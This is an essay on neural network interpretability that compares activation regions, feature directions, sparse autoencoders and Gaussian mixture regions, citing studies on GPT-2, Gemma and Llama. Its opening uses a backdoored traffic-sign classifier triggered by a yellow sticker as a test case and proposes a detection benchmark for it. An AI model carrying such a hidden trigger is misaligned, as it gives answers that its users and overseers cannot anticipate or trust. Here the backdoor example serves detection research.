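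Backdoors are a natural test case. Suppose someone has secretly trained a traffic-sign classifier to answer "speed limit" whenever a small yellow sticker is visible. A snow-covered stop sign is an unusual input, but the network may recognise it in the usual way. A speed-limit sign with the sticker looks almost normal and the network classifies it correctly, but the sticker alone would have produced the same answer.

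A region might indicate the reason for an output. In the toy network, the output is 0.3 at both (0.8, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.8). The first point has pattern 1001, where the output depends only on x1, and the second has pattern 0101, where it depends only on x2. If x1 had determined the output in every trusted example, the pattern 0101 would correctly reveal a new reason for the output, which the output alone could not reveal.

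But one region can cover several reasons, and one reason can span several regions. The inputs (0.7, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.7) also give 0.3 and share the pattern 1101, even though the output comes mostly from x1 for the first and from x2 for the second. An idle neuron can split a region in two without changing how the network computes its output. In a large network, nearly every input has a new pattern, but it is implausible that the network has a new reason for every answer.

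To better reflect the reasons for a network's output, a detector should ignore neurons that don't affect the output and measure how much the others contribute. Cheng and colleagues' monitor partly does this by comparing an input only with training images of the predicted class and, in the traffic-sign network, using only influential neurons. Liu and colleagues go further by multiplying each activation by a gradient, which improved their detector considerably. But a gradient, like a coefficient of a local linear map, can be zero even when the corresponding neuron or input matters to the output.

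The benchmarks above don't test any of this, because they define an unusual image by the collection it comes from. A better test would use a network with a known backdoor and compare images that get the same answer with and without the trigger. The detector would be fitted using only trusted images. The test would also need a control with a harmless sticker, because the detector might otherwise be responding to the presence of a sticker rather than to a change in how the network reached its answer. Running the same test on activation patterns, real-valued activations, contributions and output probabilities would show whether activation patterns provide any information about how the network reached its answer that the other measures don't.

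## Regions compared with directions and other units

An explanation based on regions has to offer something that simpler methods don't. Most researchers who look for meaningful units inside networks use directions, so the case for regions depends on what directions leave out. Black and colleagues argue that directions leave out the effects of a network's nonlinearities.

### The argument for including regions

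On the simplest version of the direction view, the direction of an activation vector determines its meaning, and its length determines only how strongly that meaning is present. This would hold in a fully linear network, where, biases aside, doubling one layer's activations would double all later ones and leave the predicted class unchanged. In a ReLU network, doubling them can switch later neurons on or off, which changes the direction of the later activations. A direction therefore keeps its meaning only within some range of lengths, which the simple view gives no way to find. In InceptionV1, region boundaries marked at most the lower limit of that range.

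Superposition gives a second reason to consider nonlinearities. Take a simplified version of an example from Black and colleagues, in which neuron A responds to cat ears and car wheels, and neuron B to dog noses and car wheels. If both activations are either 0 or 1, a cat ear gives (1, 0), a dog nose gives (0, 1) and a wheel gives (1, 1). A later neuron can pick out the wheel by computing

ReLU(A + B − 1),

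which is 1 for the wheel and 0 for the ear or the nose alone. The ReLU silences the interference between features that share neurons.

A picture with both a cat ear and a dog nose also gives (1, 1), so the neuron outputs 1 even though the picture has no wheel. Adding a dog nose to an empty picture doesn't change this neuron's output, but adding it to a picture with a cat ear raises the output from 0 to 1. So the effect of one feature depends on which others are present.

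Black and colleagues conclude that even a complete list of feature directions would not be enough to explain a network. Each combination of features interferes in its own way and may switch different neurons on or off, and it's hard to predict which ones without running the network. But they allow that directions might suffice if interference is always negligible on real inputs. How much we need regions is therefore an empirical question, and in their experiments they found some directions that kept their meaning across all the regions of a layer.

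### What the direction view already allows

The direction view doesn't require the network to be linear. We can interpret the directions before and after a nonlinearity, then explain how the nonlinearity turns one set into the other. In the example, the neuron receives signals for ears, noses and wheels and produces a signal for wheels by requiring both A and B. A linear layer could only recombine the features it received, so anyone who studies directions should expect nonlinearities to perform operations like this one.

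Every ReLU network has linear regions, even one with random weights, so their presence is no evidence that they are the right units of explanation. To be the right units, they have to make the network easier to understand or predict. Black and colleagues acknowledge that regions are far harder to reason about than directions, and that meanings hold only locally when regions are the units. They say they are not sure whether the gains outweigh these drawbacks.

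The wheel example needs a boundary, the line A + B = 1, but each boundary belongs to a single neuron. A region is a combination of the states of all neurons, so ten neurons of this kind would have ten thresholds to explain and up to 1,024 regions. One can therefore accept that explanations must include nonlinearities and still reject regions as the units.

### Whether normalisation makes length irrelevant

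The argument about length looks weaker for language models. Before each feed-forward layer, GPT-2 applies LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides the result by their spread. Doubling a vector doubles both the differences from the average and the spread, so LayerNorm's output stays the same. The feed-forward layer therefore responds identically to all vectors that point in the same direction, as the post *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic* points out. In the post, "monosemantic" means only that the layer applies one affine map to all of these vectors, which is weaker than having one meaning.

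Such a layer still has regions, but before normalisation they are cones, each a set of neighbouring directions. The two views therefore differ less here than in InceptionV1, the source of the evidence about scaling, which doesn't rescale each activation vector in this way.

But this applies only to the length of the whole vector. Suppose normalisation just divides a vector by its length, and a neuron switches on if the first entry of the result exceeds 0.8. One feature of strength a contributes (a, 0), and another contributes (0, 1). If only the first feature is present, the result is (1, 0) at any strength, and the neuron is on. If both are present, a = 1 gives a first entry of 0.71 and the neuron is off, while a = 2 gives 0.89 and the neuron is on. So a feature's strength matters when the vector also contains another feature, as it nearly always does in a language model.

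The discussion under *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic* suggests testing how much this matters by gradually rotating a real activation towards a feature's direction and measuring how smoothly the layer's output changes. If it changes smoothly, the many small switches along the way mostly average out, and we can ignore the regions.

*Re-Examining LayerNorm* warns against relying on either view here. Normalisation leaves directions unchanged but bends lines and planes, including region boundaries, and a network with LayerNorm as its only nonlinearity can learn to classify MNIST digits. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) argues that the architecture of language models favours directions. Their components exchange information through linear maps, which the paper says requires directions that keep the same meaning in every context. That would explain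 why directions work well for describing what passes between layers, but a feed-forward layer still applies a nonlinearity to its input.

### Combining features

A more serious problem for regions is that features can combine in so many ways. Suppose a layer has k neurons, each of which switches on when one of k independent features is present. There are k directions to explain but up to 2^k regions, because every combination of features has its own activation pattern. With 20 features, that is 20 directions or up to 1,048,576 regions. Directions also help with new combinations. If we know the directions for "red" and "square", we can recognise a red square in the network's activations even if we have never seen one.

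The difference is smaller if features are rare. If each of the 20 features is present in 5 percent of inputs, 92 percent of inputs have at most two of them. These inputs fall in only 211 regions, which is still about ten times the number of directions.

Directions also lose some of their advantage if features interact, as the ear and the nose did. If every pair of 20 features had a joint effect, we would have to explain 210 things: the 20 features and 190 pairs. A list of all the regions would be the shortest explanation only if the effect of each combination was unrelated to the effects of its parts. Black and colleagues don't expect this, and write that the interactions "almost definitely have statistical and geometric structure".

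Grouping regions into clusters doesn't separate the features that are combined in them. As Black and colleagues point out, a set of clusters is like a dictionary in which only one entry can be active at a time. A cluster containing only photographs of dogs in snow would have one clear description, but it wouldn't separate "dog" from "snow" or give any information about cats in snow. Lee Sharkey, one of the paper's two lead authors, later explained in an online discussion that they had chosen clustering to show that small regions have a single meaning. That meaning can still be a combination of features.

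The paper suggests doing so by looking for something like directions among the activation patterns. These would be sets of neurons that tend to switch together, perhaps one set for "dog" and one for "snow", and each pattern would be described as a combination of several sets. Sharkey strongly expected such sets to interact, in which case adding them would not always work. For example, if "dog" requires some neuron to be on and "snow" requires it to be off, no pattern can contain both sets. Sharkey did not yet know how to solve this problem.

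Black and colleagues also propose describing how a network moves groups of inputs. The network brings together inputs that look different but mean the same thing, such as two very different pictures of cats, and separates inputs that look alike but mean different things. This is a reasonable summary of the combined effect of the local linear maps, but it doesn't identify the features that determine which inputs belong together.

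In *41* (2025), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Sharkey describes a later method that decomposes a network's parameters instead of its activations, partly because of conceptual and practical problems with sparse autoencoders.

### Where sparse autoencoders fall short

A sparse autoencoder lets several dictionary entries be active at once, so it can in principle describe "dog" and "snow" separately. But its training rewards using few entries per input, which can lead it to learn single entries for combinations. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have six entries, three for colours and three for shapes, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine entries, one for each combination, and use a single entry for the blue square. The larger dictionary is sparser but no longer represents the colour that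 a blue square and a blue circle share. If this went far enough, the dictionary would become a list of clusters and have the same problem as regions.

To see how often dictionary entries can be broken into parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 entries of a dictionary for GPT-2 small. It approximated each entry as a sum of about four entries from a new dictionary of 2,304. A language model given descriptions of an entry's parts picked the right entry from five candidates 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55 percent of the variance among the entries, so much of the larger dictionary's content doesn't reduce to them.

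Using a small dictionary doesn't solve the problem either, because a dictionary with 768 entries had nothing similar to the "make sure" entry in a dictionary with 1,536. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of basic features, and they recommend choosing the size that suits the task.

Curved structures cause a different problem. Language models often represent quantities such as dates, temperatures and colours along curves or surfaces, and the days of the week form a loop. Barez and colleagues therefore use "feature" for any representation of a concept that people can interpret, whether it is a direction or a curved surface. If a loop lies in a plane, the few directions that span the plane are enough to describe it. An autoencoder could learn these directions and use them for all seven days, or it could learn a separate direction for each day.

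Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five types of sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how well a few entries could reconstruct each curve. Accuracy kept improving as entries were added, well past the number that should have been enough. Many entries covered overlapping stretches of the same curve, which they call dilution. Among the entries for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, so they were active for one year in every ten, while others responded to the decade.

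Together, the entries thus approximate a curve with short linear pieces, much as a ReLU network approximates a curved function. No single piece shows that the days form a loop, and a list of linear regions would have the same shortcoming. Bhalla and colleagues tried to reassemble the pieces by estimating whether each entry's being active makes each other entry more or less likely to be active, given all the rest. This recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed a previously unknown group for measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. But they consider the method a workaround, because many entries respond to several things, which makes the groups less distinct.

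### Regions inside a sparse autoencoder

The usual kinds of sparse autoencoder have linear regions of their own, so they aren't a complete alternative to regions. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) shows that each region corresponds to one set of active entries, and the inputs that activate a given entry form a union of these regions. *SplInterp* (2025) shows that the regions of Top-K autoencoders, which keep only the K highest-scoring entries, form a power diagram. A power diagram is a generalisation of the map one gets by assigning every point to the nearest of several centres.

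These regions belong to the autoencoder and need not match those of the network it describes. There are also far too many to interpret one by one. The dictionary for GPT-2 small has 49,152 entries, of which about 42 are active on average, and there are more than 10^145 ways to choose 42 entries from the dictionary. People who use autoencoders avoid this problem by interpreting each entry separately.

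Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, look for units of intermediate size. In an ordinary ReLU autoencoder, each entry has a gate, the condition that makes it active. The gate is open on one side of a flat boundary, and that side often includes several unrelated concepts, but a full activation pattern may cover too few inputs. They therefore choose a few gates and group the inputs for which all of those gates are open, regardless of the other gates.

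In their theory, such a unit can pick out a concept with one gate if a flat boundary separates the concept from everything else. With several gates, it can do so if no other input lies inside the smallest convex shape that contains all the concept's members. A cluster surrounded by others therefore needs several gates. Even several gates cannot pick out a ring around another cluster, because the inputs that satisfy all the gates form a convex region.

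To test this, Zhang and colleagues ranked the gates by how well each one matched a labelled concept, then combined the best ones. They measured the match with F1, which is 1 when the unit selects all members of the concept and nothing else. The table shows some results for ReLU autoencoders trained on artificial data, image representations and text representations.

| Concept | Best single gate | Combined gates | Number combined |
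|---|---|---|---|
| Surrounded cluster, artificial data | 0.405 | 0.887 | 7 |
| Tench (a fish), photographs | 0.446 | 0.768 | 5 |
| One-star reviews | 0.541 | 0.590 | 3 |

The gain can't be negative, because a single gate is one of the options, but the first two improvements are large. Of the 15 image and text concepts, 13 had their best ReLU score with more than one gate. But when Top-K autoencoders were included, 12 of the 15 had their best overall score with a single Top-K gate. A Top-K gate opens only if its entry is among the K largest, so its region already has many boundaries. An explanation that mentions only one entry may therefore leave out how complicated the region is.

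The match was much worse in a language model. Zhang and colleagues searched 36 Gemma 2 2B autoencoders for entries that represent a word's first letter. For each letter, they took the most selective entry that was active on at least 70 percent of the words. Only 5 percent of these entries closely matched their letter. The one for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so it seems to represent something like "b near the start".

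Combining two gates sometimes produced a clear new concept. For example, one entry for ancient names and another for outdated words were both active on words such as "ancient" and "fossil". A simple rule described 31 percent of such overlaps well, compared with 1 to 4 percent of the sets where one entry was active and the other was not. So partial patterns can be meaningful, but most overlaps had no good description.

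### Gaussian regions with local directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, combine regions and directions differently. They model a layer's activations as a mixture of Gaussian clouds. Each cloud has a centre and ten directions along which its activations mainly vary, so an activation is approximately

centre + offset along the local directions.

In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, one centre represented film and fiction genres, and its local directions separated fantasy from television series and spy stories.

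The method fits these clouds to where activations lie, without using the weights in later layers, so the clouds are not linear regions. Two activations in the same cloud can have different activation patterns and different local linear maps. The method's success therefore supports describing activations locally, but it doesn't show that the boundaries at which neurons switch are meaningful.

Shafran and colleagues first tested localisation, finding the part of an activation that holds a particular piece of information. They changed only that part and checked whether the model's answer changed as it should. The first three tasks in each model concern facts about places, and the last concerns the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. The table shows accuracy in percent. DBM and DAS are supervised, and the other two methods also used a supervised step to select the relevant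 components.

| Model | Information | Sparse autoencoder | Gaussian regions | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Answer position | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
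| Llama 3.1 8B | Country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Answer position | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

Gaussian regions beat the sparse autoencoder on all eight tasks, though they may have had an advantage because Shafran and colleagues fitted them to the benchmark's training data. In a further test on Gemma, using only the regions' centres made almost no difference for facts about places but reduced accuracy on answer position from 80 to 39 percent. This means the region was enough for facts about places, but answer position also required the local directions.

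Shafran and colleagues next tested steering, which means changing an activation to make the model write about a chosen concept. They moved activations towards a cloud's centre and had a language model rate the text for fluency and relevance. The median score was roughly double that of steering by dictionary entries in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, although one of the two Llama layers did worse. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than either method.

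The comparison used a separate random set of concepts for each method, and these sets may not have been equally easy. Moving an activation towards a centre also shrinks what it already contained, whereas adding a direction leaves that in place. The shrinking hardly matters for the prompt used, "I think that", but it could erase important information from a longer one.

The largest difference was in how much of each description people could interpret. Weighted by size, interpretable parts made up 96 percent of the total for Gaussian regions and 29 percent for sparse autoencoders. But the criteria differed: a sparse autoencoder's dictionary entry counted as interpretable if its existing description fitted the context, while a Gaussian region's local offset counted if the activation's nearest neighbours in the cloud shared a concept that the most distant ones lacked. The second test may be easier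 to pass, since nearby activations usually have something in common.

Local directions reduce the problem of combinations, because one cloud can cover many mixtures of its ten directions, but they don't remove it. Broad concepts such as emotions spread over several clouds, and 61 percent of the clouds examined shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. Each cloud's directions are also learned separately. The largest version has about 32,000 clouds and some 320,000 local directions, and nothing in the model links the direction for plural nouns in one cloud to the corresponding direction in another.
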